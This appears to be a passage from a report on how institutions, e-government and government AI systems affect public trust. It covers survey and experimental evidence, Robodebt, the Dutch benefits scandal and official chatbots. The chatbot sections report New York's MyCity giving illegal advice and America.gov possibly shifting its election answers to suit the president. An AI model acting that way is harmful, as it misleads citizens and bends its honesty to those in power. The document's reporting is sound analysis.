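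Sønderskov and Dinesen conclude that, among the changes that affected all generations, better institutions had the strongest effect on Danes' trust in other people. Denmark's score on an international index of government quality rose over the years the index covers, and Danes' trust in their institutions rose after a delay. In the 2008 survey, Danes with the least institutional trust had an estimated 56% probability of trusting most people, compared with 87% for those with the most.

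Growing trust in institutions can explain only a small part of Denmark's rise in trust in strangers. Average institutional trust there rose by no more than about a tenth of its scale. Even if institutional trust caused the whole 31-point gap in trust in strangers between people who trust institutions least and most, its growth would account for only about 3 points of the 32-point rise. Surveys may understate the effect, because better courts and cleaner administration could make people more honest without changing what they say about institutions. Still, neither institutional trust nor replacement comes close to explaining the rise. Denmark is therefore good evidence that a whole country can become more trusting, but much weaker evidence of how that happens.

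### Changing the institution in an experiment

Trust in strangers is higher in countries that protect property rights well, but Povitkina, Martinangeli and Jagers (2026) point out that countries also differ in history and culture, and that experiments on institutional quality remain scarce. Experiments can address one limitation of the panel studies because they vary the institution itself.

Rothstein and Daniel Eek ran an early experiment with students in Sweden and Romania, who read stories about an invented country. Students who read that its officials took bribes judged the ordinary citizens in the story to be less trustworthy. This fits the idea that people infer how trustworthy strangers are from how officials behave, though the students had nothing at stake when judging characters in a story.

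In *Institutional Quality Causes Social Trust* (2020), Martinangeli, Povitkina and colleagues had participants play a game about paying into a shared fund, in which a go-between could embezzle the money. The researchers randomly varied how well the institution could prevent embezzlement, then had the participants play a trust game. Those who had faced the weak institution trusted others less. This result is relevant to AI intermediaries because the possibility that the go-between was corrupt was enough to damage trust between the people it served, even if they did not know of any theft.

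Institutions can also raise trust in strangers. In *Institutional Quality, Culture, and Norms of Cooperation* (Cassar, d'Adda and Grosjean, 2014), 346 people in Italy and Kosovo traded in a market game under randomly assigned legal institutions, some of which gave traders stronger reasons to be honest. They played a trust game before and after trading, with no enforcement either time. Each one-percentage-point drop in the chance of meeting a dishonest trader raised trust by 7 to 11% and trustworthiness by 13 to 19%. This counts against the crowding-out view, because good behaviour continued after enforcement had stopped. But the second trust game followed soon after the trading, so the experiment cannot show whether the effect lasts.

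Information about an institution seems to affect trust in strangers less than experience of one does. Spadaro and colleagues told 94 people, recruited through an Austrian university, that they were playing a trust game with someone from an unnamed country. Half read that the country's police were skilled and responsible, and half read that they were poorly qualified and neglected their duties. Average trust in those police was 5.15 out of 7 in the first group and 2.43 in the second, but the amounts of money the two groups sent did not differ significantly.

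Spadaro and colleagues nevertheless report an indirect effect, in which people who read about good police felt more secure, and those who felt more secure thought better of their partner and sent more. This evidence is weak because the researchers assigned the police descriptions at random but not the feelings of security, and people who feel safe may simply be more trusting. In their European survey data from 180,051 people in 16 countries, feeling safe when walking alone after dark accounted for only 4% of the link between institutional trust and trust in strangers. The experiment's sample of 94 was also too small to rule out a modest effect of the police descriptions.

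The panel studies are the best guide to the size of the effect outside the laboratory. In Denmark and Chile, a rise of 0.1 in someone's institutional trust goes with a rise of roughly 1 to 3 points out of 100 in trust in strangers. Few public services, digital or otherwise, are likely to raise institutional trust by 0.1 on their own. A survey experiment using the yes-or-no question about "most people" would need about 10,000 people in each group to detect a 2-point difference reliably. A small trial that finds no change in users' trust in strangers is therefore very weak evidence that there was none, and a small trial that finds a large change is probably wrong.

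## What putting public services online did to trust in government

Governments began to move services online in the 1990s, and by the early 2000s many officials and researchers hoped that this would win back lost trust. They called it e-government, a term that covers everything from a web page of opening hours to a portal where people file taxes, pay fines and apply for permits. The American nonprofit Council for Excellence in Government (2003) described citizens as leaving the queue to deal with government online. E-government is the closest precedent for official chatbots, and the later research is much less encouraging than the early results.

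### The route that reformers hoped for

The woman who needs a building permit can apply online at any hour, without meeting a clerk who might hint at a bribe. *E-government and Political Trust* (Liu, 2024) explains why this might raise her trust in government. Quick service shows that officials are competent, published information lets her check on them, and a feedback channel shows that they will listen. She rarely sees ministries or parliament at work, so she judges them by the offices she deals with. Researchers call trust built through such dealings process-based trust.

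On this account, a good website makes people satisfied with a service, satisfaction makes them confident in the agency, and that confidence makes them trust the government. An effect that passes through several steps usually shrinks at each one. Suppose, for illustration, that using a good website raises satisfaction by 0.3 standard deviations (a standard deviation is roughly how far a typical person is from the average). Suppose each standard deviation of satisfaction then adds 0.3 to confidence in the agency, and each standard deviation of confidence adds 0.2 to trust in government. Trust in government would rise by 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.018 standard deviations. Although each step has an effect, a trial would need nearly 50,000 people in each group to detect the result reliably.

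### What the early surveys found

Early surveys seemed to confirm the hope that putting services online would raise trust in government. Parent, Vandebeek and Gemino (2004), in *Building citizen trust through e-government*, surveyed 182 Canadian voters online and concluded that dealing with government online had a significant positive effect on trust. Tolbert and Mossberger (2006), in *The effects of E-government on trust and confidence in government*, analysed a Pew survey of Americans and found a significant link between trust and using a local government's website. Users also tended to see government as more open, effective and responsive.

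In *Linking citizen satisfaction with e-government and trust in government*, Welch, Hinnant and Moon (2005) used data from the Council for Excellence in Government and found that people who used government websites were more satisfied with e-government, and that people who were more satisfied with e-government trusted the government more. Most were content with the information they found online, but some were dissatisfied with transactions and with how well the sites responded to them.

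Welch and Hinnant (2003) found that internet use was associated with more satisfaction with the government's transparency but less satisfaction with its interactivity, meaning how well people could communicate with it online. Both kinds of satisfaction were associated with higher trust. The internet may therefore have raised trust by informing people and lowered it by making them impatient with websites that could not answer their questions.

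### Who uses a government website

All these surveys compare users with non-users, or satisfied people with dissatisfied ones. People who already trust the government are probably more willing to use its websites, since filing a tax return online means handing over personal data. The surveys would therefore probably show a link between use and trust even if the websites had no effect.

Suppose a town has 1,000 adults, half of whom trust the government. If 60% of those who trust it use its website, compared with 40% of those who distrust it, the website has 300 trusting users and 200 distrusting ones. A survey would then show that 60% of users trust the government, compared with 40% of non-users, even if the website changed nobody's mind.

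Many researchers treat trust as a cause of e-government use. *The Effects of Trust on Behavioral Intention and Use Behavior*, a meta-analysis of 90 studies, concludes that trust affects both whether people intend to use e-government and whether they actually do. *Trust, Risk, Privacy and Security in e-Government Use*, a meta-analysis of 68 studies by Gupta, Hooda and colleagues, also models trust in government as a cause of use. These meta-analyses do not prove that trust comes first, because they fit models to correlations from earlier studies, and a correlation does not show which variable causes the other. The early surveys, which treated use as a cause of trust, have the same limitation.

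Both Welch and colleagues and Tolbert and Mossberger used two-stage models, a common way to deal with this problem. Typically, the researcher predicts who will use a website from something that should not itself affect trust, such as whether broadband reaches their street, and then tests whether the predicted users are more trusting. Suitable predictors are hard to find. Streets with broadband may be richer, for example, and richer people may trust more for other reasons. Two-stage models therefore make the early results somewhat more credible, but they cannot replace an experiment or a panel study.

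*Building trust through messaging and new e-government services in Kenya* (Chen, Kombo and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a 2011 argument by Frank Bannister and Regina Connolly that governments may be too hopeful about gaining trust by digitizing, because the relationship between digitization and trust is complex and has many dimensions. Chen and colleagues, who tested a Kenyan county portal in an experiment, also cite Bannister and Connolly and the early survey researchers for the view that the trust people start with strongly affects how much digitization can add.

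### Trust in the agency and trust in the government

Even if a website improves people's opinion of the agency that runs it, it may not increase their trust in government as a whole. Morgeson, VanAmburg and Mithas (2011), in *Misplaced Trust*, studied 787 users of American federal services and concluded that e-government may raise people's confidence in the future performance of the agency they dealt with. But it did not make people more satisfied with the interaction, and it was not correlated with trust in the federal government overall. A sample of 787 can reliably detect a correlation of about 0.1, so this result rules out a large correlation but not a very small one.

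Morgeson and colleagues' findings on satisfaction seem to contradict those of Welch and colleagues because the two groups asked about different things. Welch and colleagues measured satisfaction with e-government itself, while Morgeson and colleagues measured satisfaction with the whole dealing with an agency. Someone may find a tax website excellent but be less satisfied with the whole dealing because they resent the tax bill or the months it takes to get a refund.

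Satisfaction with government websites can rise while satisfaction with government as a whole falls. *E-Gov Gets an E for Effort* (Lager, 2005) reported that American government websites scored 73.9 out of 100 on the American Customer Satisfaction Index, up 2.5% in a year, while the federal government as a whole scored 71.3, down 1.1%.

The pooled surveys from 143 countries show a similar split on a larger scale. While services were moving online, trust in the civil service rose and trust in parliaments fell. Something other than digitization probably contributed to the civil service's gain, because trust in the police rose even more, and people deal with the police mostly in person.

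Research in China gives more support to the hope that online services raise trust by improving people's view of government. In *How does e-government use affect citizens’ trust in government*, Li and Shang (2023) surveyed 1,668 users in five cities. E-government use was indirectly associated with higher trust, through higher ratings of the government's integrity, performance and responsiveness. The link was weaker among people who expected more of their government, and it varied by type of use and level of government. Because the survey covered only users, it provides little evidence about how they differ from people who avoid government websites.

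According to Li and Shang, expectations matter because people judge a service against them. If a permit takes five days, an applicant who expected ten is pleased and one who expected two is annoyed. So once people come to expect an improvement, providing it no longer builds trust, but failing to provide it still reduces trust.

Liu's thesis tested whether e-government reduces corruption and raises trust, using data from 59 countries between 2004 and 2022. It compared each country with itself over time, as the panel studies did with individuals. Countries that advanced faster in e-government did not gain more trust than others or become measurably less corrupt.

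Liu's result is a useful check on the single-country surveys, but it is weak evidence that e-government has no effect on trust. Only one of the three parts of the United Nations index that Liu used measures online services. The others measure telecommunications and education, so a country can raise its score by laying cable. The trust figures come from the World Values Survey, which polls each country only every few years, so there are few changes to compare. They also measure trust in governments and parliaments, whereas most online services are run by agencies that implement policy. Trust was highest in Tajikistan, China and Vietnam, where some respondents may be afraid to criticize the government. Liu also tried to isolate the effect of e-government by using the share of people living in cities to predict a country's e-government score, but the prediction was too weak to settle whether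 e-government affects trust.

### Less bribery

Studies of particular services give more reason to think that going online can reduce corruption. In Liu's review of these studies, the effect is clearest for petty corruption, the small payments people make to clerks to get or speed up a service. A portal that applies fixed rules takes away the clerk's power to delay an application, keeps applicant and clerk apart, and leaves a record. Corruption fell in Seoul after the city government put its licensing procedures online, along with the name of the official responsible, the timeline for a decision and a way to complain. When India sent welfare money to recipients directly through electronic payments, less of it went missing on the way. In Kenya, electronic tax filing made people see tax officials as less corrupt.

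Results are more mixed for grand corruption, in which senior officials collude with contractors. Some researchers found that publishing procurement information reduced it substantially, while others found little or no effect, perhaps because senior officials still decide who qualifies to bid. One comparison of 149 countries between 1996 and 2006 linked e-government to lower perceived corruption, but the effect was statistically significant only outside the OECD. Online services can do less to reduce corruption where few people have to bribe a clerk.

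Showing that cleaner administration then raises trust is harder, since many OECD parliaments did not regain trust when perceived corruption fell. Yan, Wang and Wu's *Fiscal Transparency Online and Public Trust* traces the connection step by step in Baimiao, a township in China's Sichuan province whose government put its finances online. It concludes that this kind of openness may improve trust, but that the improvement depended on rapid local development rather than on officials becoming more accountable. The evidence comes from only one township, though it fits Li and Shang's finding that people's view of the government's performance is part of what connects e-government to trust. Residents may care more about what the money pays for than about being able to read the accounts.

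### Estonia's online elections

Estonia looks like the strongest case for the hopeful view. In 2005 it became the first country to hold nationwide internet voting, and Estonian World's *The digital republic* expected more than half of voters in the 2025 local elections to vote from home. ODIHR, the elections and human rights office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, has found that the public generally trusts the system, and attributes that trust to the system's transparency.

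However, according to Chen and colleagues' summary, *State versus Technology* (Romanov, Duenas Cid and Leets, 2025) found that high trust in institutions drives Estonians' use of internet voting and is a key reason for their confidence in it. The study measured trust in institutions separately from trust in the technology.

*Trust in government or in technology*, a 2025 study that combined a survey with an online experiment, found that Estonians who trusted the government also tended to trust the online voting system, and that both kinds of trust made them more willing to vote online. But trust in the technology mattered more to whether they chose online voting over a polling station. This is not surprising, because someone who suspects the government of rigging elections has reason to doubt paper ballots too, while someone who suspects only the software can avoid it by voting in person.

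Good experience does play some part. In preliminary results, *Trust in Internet Voting* (Duenas-Cid and Romanov, 2025) found that Estonians who trust the system link that trust to having used it successfully and to the state's ability to build digital services. Those who distrust it worry about politics and manipulation. A smoother voting application would please the first group but would not address the second group's worries. The Estonian e-Governance Academy attributes the country's trust in digital elections to long-term investment and institutional continuity, which another government could not copy by buying the same software.

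None of this shows that voting online made Estonians trust their state more. The studies mainly explain who votes online and why. Estonians already trusted their state enough to vote online, so their experience is weak evidence of what digitization would do for a state that people distrust.

### What to expect from a more capable channel

Early users of online public services complained about poor interactivity, and an official chatbot could be more interactive than a website. It can respond to questions about unusual cases at any hour, while a website offers only general rules. If poor interactivity was holding trust back, fixing it should help, probably especially for people who find official language difficult.

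The gain in trust would mostly go to the agency that runs the chatbot. Morgeson and colleagues found no sign that e-government increased trust in the federal government overall, and a tax office's chatbot is no more obviously connected to parliament than its website was. The panel studies suggest that any effect on trust in strangers would be smaller still.

Expectations will also rise. People who use capable AI models at work or at home will compare the tax office's chatbot with them, and a clumsy chatbot could leave people less satisfied than a plain web page would have. A chatbot that only explains the rules is also unlikely to reduce bribery. Portals reduced it by taking decisions away from the clerk, and an applicant who still needs the clerk's signature after talking to a chatbot can still be asked for money.

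Self-selection will make early results look better than they are. As the town of 1,000 adults shows, it would mean little if an agency reported that people who use its chatbot trust the agency more. The agency should instead offer the chatbot to randomly chosen people and compare everyone who received the offer, including those who ignored it, with everyone who did not. This would understate the benefit to those who used the chatbot, but it would measure the effect of offering it. If people who distrust the agency are the least likely to accept the offer, most of the benefit will go to people who already trusted the agency, unless staff also use the chatbot to help those who phone or visit.

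## Automated decisions and chatbots in government

Governments use some automated systems to make decisions or steer officials toward them, for example by flagging a benefit claim as possible fraud, and others to answer questions. People can lose money through a wrong decision even if they did nothing wrong, whereas a wrong answer harms only those who act on it.

Automated decisions and chatbots can both fail on fairness, explanation and appeal, though in different ways. A decision system may apply a rule that is wrong for some people, or single out one group for extra checks. The person affected may receive a demand for money without the calculation behind it, and may have to disprove it with records they no longer have. A chatbot may give worse answers to people who write less fluently. Its answers often link to the official source, which makes them easier to check than a fraud score. But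 someone who loses money by following a wrong answer usually has no formal decision to appeal.

### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used a scheme popularly known as Robodebt to recover welfare overpayments. According to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, the Department of Human Services designed the scheme to recover money going back to the 2010–11 financial year, and it relied heavily on "income averaging".

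Australian benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight. Under income averaging, the department took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight. If this was more than the person had reported, the department raised a debt against them. Suppose a woman earned $26,000 in six months of work, then spent six months on benefits and correctly reported no earnings. Averaging gives her $1,000 in every fortnight, so she appears to have hidden $13,000 while on benefits. The method is reliable only for people with steady incomes, and many people on benefits move in and out of work.

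The department then left recipients to explain the discrepancy, sometimes with payslips that were years old. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes people who could not answer the letters because of disability, disadvantage or distress. The scheme was supposed to exclude or help vulnerable recipients, but the markers that identified them often lapsed. Tribunal members repeatedly rejected income averaging in individual appeals, but the department kept using the method against other recipients.

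*Accountability and justice*, which argued for a public inquiry into Australia's Robodebt scheme, estimates that the government raised $1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly $4,000 each. The government pursued about 381,000 of them, often through private debt collectors, to repay almost $752 million. A statement by the Prime Minister of Australia, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, puts the number of victims at more than 500,000.

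Robodebt faced heavy criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept raising debts from averaged income alone until November 2019, according to the later public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. In 2020 the government settled a class action and cancelled every debt based even partly on averaging. The Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

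The system divided by 26 and used no model trained on data, so it was not AI in the modern sense. Automation mattered because it let the department send out huge numbers of demands without an official checking whether each one made sense. In a preface reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes called averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable". A better computer system using the same rule would therefore have caused the same harm.

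The Australian Academy of the Humanities quotes the Commission's finding that Robodebt "undermined trust in government and confidence in the social security system". The finding is plausible, given that the Commission heard 115 witnesses, but it doesn't include a measure of how much trust fell.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Machine learning played a limited part in the Dutch scandal. The Dutch tax authority paid parents a childcare allowance in advance and checked afterwards whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 it used a model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and officials reviewed those with high scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the model used whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen as a risk indicator. It also found that the reviewing officials were not told why an application had scored highly, so they had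 no good way to notice unfair scores.

The harm came after the review, when the tax authority often demanded the whole year's allowance back from parents who could not document part of their costs. This could mean tens of thousands of euros. The authority also labelled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which barred them from ordinary repayment plans, and many families fell deep into debt. Appeals failed for years because the country's highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law until 2019.

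A Dutch parliamentary committee described the childcare benefits affair in December 2020 as an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the next month. The state promised wrongly accused parents at least €30,000 each and has since recognized tens of thousands of victims. The Dutch data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawfully using data on nationality.

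The model helped to choose whom officials investigated, but the size of the debts came from a harsh reading of the law. Some of the worst cases began with human investigators who suspected all the customers of a particular childcare agency. The affair is good evidence that a risk model can direct an unfair policy at a minority, but it tells us little about what AI does on its own. Its effect on trust is hard to isolate. Dutch trust in parliament fell after 2020, but it had jumped at the start of the pandemic and would probably have fallen back anyway.

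### Trust in institutions that use AI

Survey experiments can separate the effect of AI from the effect of a scandal. For *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Social Trust in American Institutions*, Collins and Jones (2023) collected 18,758 responses between July 2020 and April 2021. Each respondent answered one question, rating from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the people in charge of an institution, such as American hospitals, to do what is best for society. For some respondents, the question described the institution as using AI systems.

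| Institution | Average trust, no mention of AI | Average trust when described as using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Police precincts | 4.53 | 3.73 |
| Hospitals | 4.38 | 4.02 |
| Companies | 3.76 | 3.34 |
| Government agencies | 3.05 | 3.24 |

Mentioning AI moved the police from the trusted half of the scale to the distrusted half. Some of this may be a reaction to controversial tools in general. Implicit bias training, which is meant to make staff aware of prejudices they may not notice, also lowered trust in the police, by 0.51 points, and it lowered trust in companies slightly more than AI did.

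Government agencies were the exception, with a small gain that Collins and Jones call puzzling. They suggest that Americans may trust the government even less than they trust AI. If so, the gain is weak evidence about countries where people trust their civil service.

The differences may also partly reflect which institutions respondents pictured. The phrase "police precincts that use AI" may bring to mind big-city forces with facial recognition cameras, and "government agencies that use AI" may suggest unusually modern agencies. If so, the differences would overstate or understate the effect of a familiar institution adopting AI. The survey also didn't define AI and took place before ChatGPT's release. Collins and Jones expect that familiarity with AI could shrink the penalty, as it seems to have done for computerized weather forecasts.

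Governments often respond to public worry by publishing safeguards. In *Do citizens trust trustworthy artificial intelligence?*, Kleizen and colleagues (2023) used two online survey experiments to test whether this increases trust and support. Participants read about government AI projects with measures such as human oversight, limits on data collection and protection against discrimination. The information had little or no effect on trust in the projects or support for them. People's existing trust in government, trust in AI and concern about privacy predicted their answers much better.

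That result is less discouraging than it looks, because a careless agency can also publish a list of ethical principles, and readers are right not to be moved much by one. A costly commitment, like the refunds at O'Neill's sock shop, is better evidence. A benefits agency could make a similar commitment by suspending each disputed debt until an official has checked it, which would be expensive if the agency raised many false debts.

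### What people expect of an official chatbot

Experiments on chatbots mostly measure trust in the chatbot or willingness to use it. Aoki (2020), in *An experimental study of public trust in AI chatbots in the public sector*, asked people in Japan how far they would trust the answers of a planned government chatbot. They trusted it less on parental support than on sorting household waste. Trust rose a little when the government said the chatbot was meant to benefit citizens directly, for example by giving faster answers or answers of uniform quality.

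In *When citizens meet the chatbot*, Alishani and Homburg (2025) gave Estonians short descriptions of government chatbots. People who expected the chatbot to be useful, or who trusted technology, were more inclined to use it. Privacy concerns mattered when the chatbot would provide a service but not when it would only provide information. Neither trust in government nor the chatbot's explainability was related to how inclined people were to use it.

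This is somewhat encouraging for governments that people distrust, since it suggests that citizens might still use a good chatbot. But Estonians are used to digital services, and people who say they would use a chatbot after reading a description of it may change their minds when it gives them a wrong answer. The study also doesn't show whether using a chatbot changes anyone's trust in government. The chatbots governments have already launched are the obvious place to look for evidence of that.

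### GOV.UK Chat

Britain's Government Digital Service, which runs the national website GOV.UK, has published more about its chatbot than most governments have about theirs. GOV.UK Chat searches the site's official guidance for relevant passages and sends them to one of Anthropic's Claude models, which writes an answer with links. According to the service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), one filter blocks inappropriate questions and another checks each answer before the user sees it. If the guidance covers only part of a question, the chatbot gives a partial answer.

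More than 10,000 people tried GOV.UK Chat in two public pilots. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest test to 90%, and that the chatbot now answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If the accuracy score covers only the questions it answers, about 79 of every 100 in-scope questions get an accurate answer, 9 get a flawed one and 12 get none. Many of the flawed answers are incomplete rather than false. The chatbot scored higher than popular consumer assistants on questions about government, but the published figures don't compare it with call-centre staff, whose workload it is meant to reduce.

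In a survey of people who used the chatbot in the government's app, 73% found it useful and 64% were satisfied. The survey had only 45 responses, so the true satisfaction rate could plausibly be from about 50% to 78%. The Government Digital Service says it also measured users' trust, but it gives no figure. Some users wanted to speak to an adviser who could see their personal records, which the chatbot cannot yet arrange.

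The chatbot became available in the GOV.UK app without publicity on 26 March 2026 and launched officially on 14 May. In those seven weeks, more than 7,800 people asked it more than 15,000 questions, according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). Trendall (2026), in *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, reports that the app had 563,000 registered users that month, so about 1.4% had tried the chatbot. It was answering about 300 questions a day, while some government call centres handle around 100,000 calls a day, according to Think Digital Partners' *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (2026).

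At that scale, the chatbot could hardly have changed national trust in government, whatever its quality. Its use may grow quickly, since internal research suggested it could answer up to half of routine enquiries. If it answered 10,000 questions a day at 90% accuracy, it would give about 1,000 flawed answers daily.

### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot in the autumn of 2023 to explain its rules to business owners. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) recounts what journalists found when they tested it in 2024. The chatbot suggested that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips and that landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers, both of which are illegal. It also said that shops could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law prohibits, and it did not give the correct minimum wage.

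City officials had known that the chatbot could damage public trust. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024) quotes a recording in which Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business, mentioned an Air Canada chatbot whose wrong answer about refunds had led to a lawsuit, and warned that government could not "lose that kind of trust even one time".

The city added disclaimers, improved some answers and seemed to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would answer, but it remained unreliable. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that it could fail to answer a question about business rubbish and then answer the identical question in detail. It failed on "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old" but succeeded when auditors put the words in a more standard order. Writing "nyc" instead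 of "NYC" could also change the result. The auditors point out that this sensitivity to phrasing and capitalization is likely to hurt people with learning disabilities and those who speak English as a second language.

The city and its auditors also disagreed about the chatbot's accuracy. The city claimed more than 95%, but the auditors calculated 84.8% to 92.7% for August 2025 by counting all the questions people had asked. The city said that about 2.25% of responses received negative feedback, while the auditors put negative feedback at 71%. Both figures seem to describe the same 50 complaints, which the city divided by more than 2,200 questions and the auditors divided by the 70 people who left a rating. Neither figure shows how satisfied most users were, because about 97% of the questions received no rating.

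Even the auditors' accuracy range is close to the 90% reported for GOV.UK Chat. The two teams measured accuracy differently, but the similarity shows that a single percentage doesn't measure how much harm the errors could do. An incomplete answer about childcare with a link to the full guidance is a nuisance, but an answer that tells an employer to take staff tips could lead to a fine for the employer and lost wages for the staff.

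Zohran Mamdani, who became mayor of New York in January 2026, called the city's chatbot "functionally unusable" and named cutting it as a possible saving. The city had taken it down by 4 February. Nobody seems to have published a measure of how the episode affected New Yorkers' trust in the city government.

### America.gov

On 29 September 2026, the United States launched America.gov, a chatbot that answers questions about federal services using more than 29,000 official sources (Oberoi, 2026, *The US government now has an AI chatbot*). It runs on Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok. For now it only provides information, but the government plans to let people complete forms and applications through it from early 2027.

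On its first day, the chatbot contradicted President Trump on the 2020 election, saying that official assessments had found no fraud large enough to change the outcome. When asked the same question the next day, it said it did not comment on past elections, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). It still contradicted the president's claim about record inflation under Joe Biden.

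The change was less clear-cut than a single exchange suggests. In *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, Lotz (2026) reports getting a refusal that morning while a colleague in Arkansas got an answer, then getting answers again by the afternoon. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, told Lotz that chance could explain this, because the system may treat a factual question as borderline political. The two models may also differ in what they treat as political, and the site stores some answers for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs an AI evaluation foundation, agreed that chance was possible but said the system's rules might also be shaping answers to suit the president.

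When a government chatbot contradicts the government, that is good evidence of honesty, since a government trying to mislead people would not want it to. It is no longer good evidence if officials can quietly change the answers. The public cannot see the instructions given to the models, and the agency responsible did not immediately answer Lotz's questions about them. Citizens therefore cannot tell whether an answer reflects interference or chance. A public record of those instructions, with the date of every change, would let outsiders check for interference.

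This makes polls about federal chatbots hard to interpret. In *How much, if at all, would you trust an AI chatbot* (2026), YouGov asked Americans on 5 October about a chatbot run by the federal government to answer questions about its services. The poll took place less than a week after the launch, so respondents might have been judging AI, the president or that week's news. The question also measures trust in the chatbot, which may differ from trust in the government.

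Gordon (2026), in *Governments Can Use AI to Repair Public Trust*, would rather have governments use AI to listen to residents. Drawing on nearly two decades of work with American local governments, Gordon complains that they hold meetings and collect opinions but seldom analyse what they hear. The OECD's finding on having a say gives this proposal some support, but only if officials act on what they learn.

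### What fair treatment by a machine reveals

Even a fair and accurate system might do less for trust between people than a fair official would. According to the institutional theory, people judge how far to trust strangers partly by how officials behave. A clerk who could ask for a bribe but does not shows how one member of society behaves when tempted. Software is not tempted by bribes, so people learn nothing about how others behave when it does not ask for one.

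Suppose an applicant's view of strangers rests on the equivalent of ten past encounters, six of them with honest people, so that *p* is 0.6. Meeting an honest clerk raises *p* to 7/11, or about 0.64, meeting a corrupt one lowers it to 6/11, or about 0.55, and dealing with a machine leaves it unchanged. If 90% of a country's clerks are honest, the average visit to an office would raise *p* to about 0.63, and automation would remove that gain. If only 30% are honest, the average visit would lower *p* to about 0.57, and automation would prevent that loss. On this reasoning, replacing clerks with machines should help trust in strangers most where officials are corrupt, and could slowly weaken it where they are mostly honest, as in Denmark.

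The argument covers only inference, however. A machine can discourage cheating at least as well as an honest clerk, so strangers may become more honest. Trust could then rise because it is warranted, even if people infer nothing from how the machine treats them.

Defenders of automated decisions also reply that people can learn more about an institution from a machine's decisions than from those of human officials, who vary a great deal. Collins and Jones cite a study of bail decisions in New York, in which judges' choices were hard to predict and only weakly related to the risk that a defendant would commit a crime. Decisions based on an algorithm's predictions could have cut crime, or released many more defendants without increasing it, while reducing racial disparities in jailing. Someone treated fairly by one judge learns little about how the next will decide, but if a single rule decides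 every case, one fair decision is better evidence that the others are fair.

How well people can judge an automated system's fairness from their own experience depends on whether any unfairness affects everyone alike. In the Dutch affair, a parent with Dutch citizenship could have had a smooth experience with a model that counted foreign citizenship against other parents. Robodebt applied its rule consistently, but someone with a steady income had no reason to suspect that it was producing false debts for people with irregular work. In both cases, asking satisfied users would have been a poor way to find the unfairness. A chatbot cannot be assumed to treat people consistently either, since MyCity's answers varied with capital letters.

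Automated decisions are easier to test for discrimination than a clerk's. An auditor can submit the same application twice, changing only the applicant's nationality, and compare the results. A clerk given both applications might notice the test or remember the first one. For such tests to build public trust, outside auditors need access to the system, and people need to hear the results from a source they believe.

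People may also lose more trust in a machine than in a person after the same mistake. Collins and Jones cite an experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people lost confidence in a computer forecaster faster than in a human one after seeing both make the same mistake. Other researchers have found that people prefer algorithms for some numerical estimates, so the reaction varies with the task. Still, an agency that replaces its clerks with a somewhat more accurate system could lose trust at first.

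None of the experiments on government AI described here asked participants how much they trusted strangers afterwards, so it is still only a prediction that fair treatment by a machine teaches people less about one another than fair treatment by a person. Researchers could test this by adapting the game in which a go-between could embezzle from a shared fund. They could make the go-between a person for some players and a program for others, keep the rate of honest outcomes the same, and then have everyone play a trust game.

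Agencies can automate routine decisions and still let people deal with officials. People most need someone to listen when they appeal a decision, which is also when officials have the most freedom to be fair or unfair. Robodebt's victims needed an official with the authority to look at their payslips, cancel their debts and report that the rule was wrong.

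## Whether trust in the intermediary reaches the institution behind it

Governments often rely on private companies for the AI that answers their citizens, as Britain and the United States do for GOV.UK Chat and America.gov. People also tend to trust companies more than governments. Chen and colleagues, who ran the Kenyan portal experiment, cite a 2024 survey by the public relations firm Edelman in which more people trusted business than government in 24 of 28 countries. A distrusted government might therefore hope to gain trust by using a company's AI.

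### Transfer, substitution and addition

Suppose a benefits office offers claimants an assistant with a well-known AI company's name on the screen. Trust transfer occurs if the company's reputation raises trust in the office. The effect should be strongest among claimants who trust the company and doubt the office, because the company's willingness to work with the office gives them a new reason to trust it. A substitution effect occurs if claimants gladly use the assistant but trust the office less, perhaps because they conclude that it could not do the job itself. Addition occurs if the partnership strengthens trust in both the company and the office, but only among claimants who already trusted both.

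These can all happen at once in different people, so an average may hide them. Researchers can separate them by describing the same service to everyone and varying only the provider's name.

Many claimants will instead put their questions to a general assistant such as ChatGPT, which has no contract with the office. Trust in the assistant then seems most likely to substitute for trust in the office, because claimants would credit the assistant for a clear answer while still blaming the office for the rules and the wait.

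### A county portal in Kenya

Chen and colleagues looked for these effects around Nairobi in early 2024, using My County Hub, a web portal without AI where residents can pay for parking, business permits and land rates. Safaricom, Kenya's largest phone company, developed it with county governments. In an online survey, 11,290 people were randomly assigned to read that the portal came from their county government, from Safaricom or from both. The rest of the text was identical.

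Before reading the text, respondents rated their trust on a scale from 1 (completely distrust) to 4 (completely trust). Safaricom averaged 3.52 and their county 3.15. After reading it, they rated the county again, said how likely they were to use the portal, and chose whether to see more information about the portal.

Naming the partnership had no measurable effect on trust in the county, compared with naming the county alone. Naming Safaricom alone lowered trust in the county by 0.02 points, raised willingness to use the portal by 0.05 points on another four-point scale, and raised the share asking for more information from 61% to 66%. This is the pattern substitution predicts, but the loss of trust is tiny and statistically significant only after adjusting for people's earlier answers.

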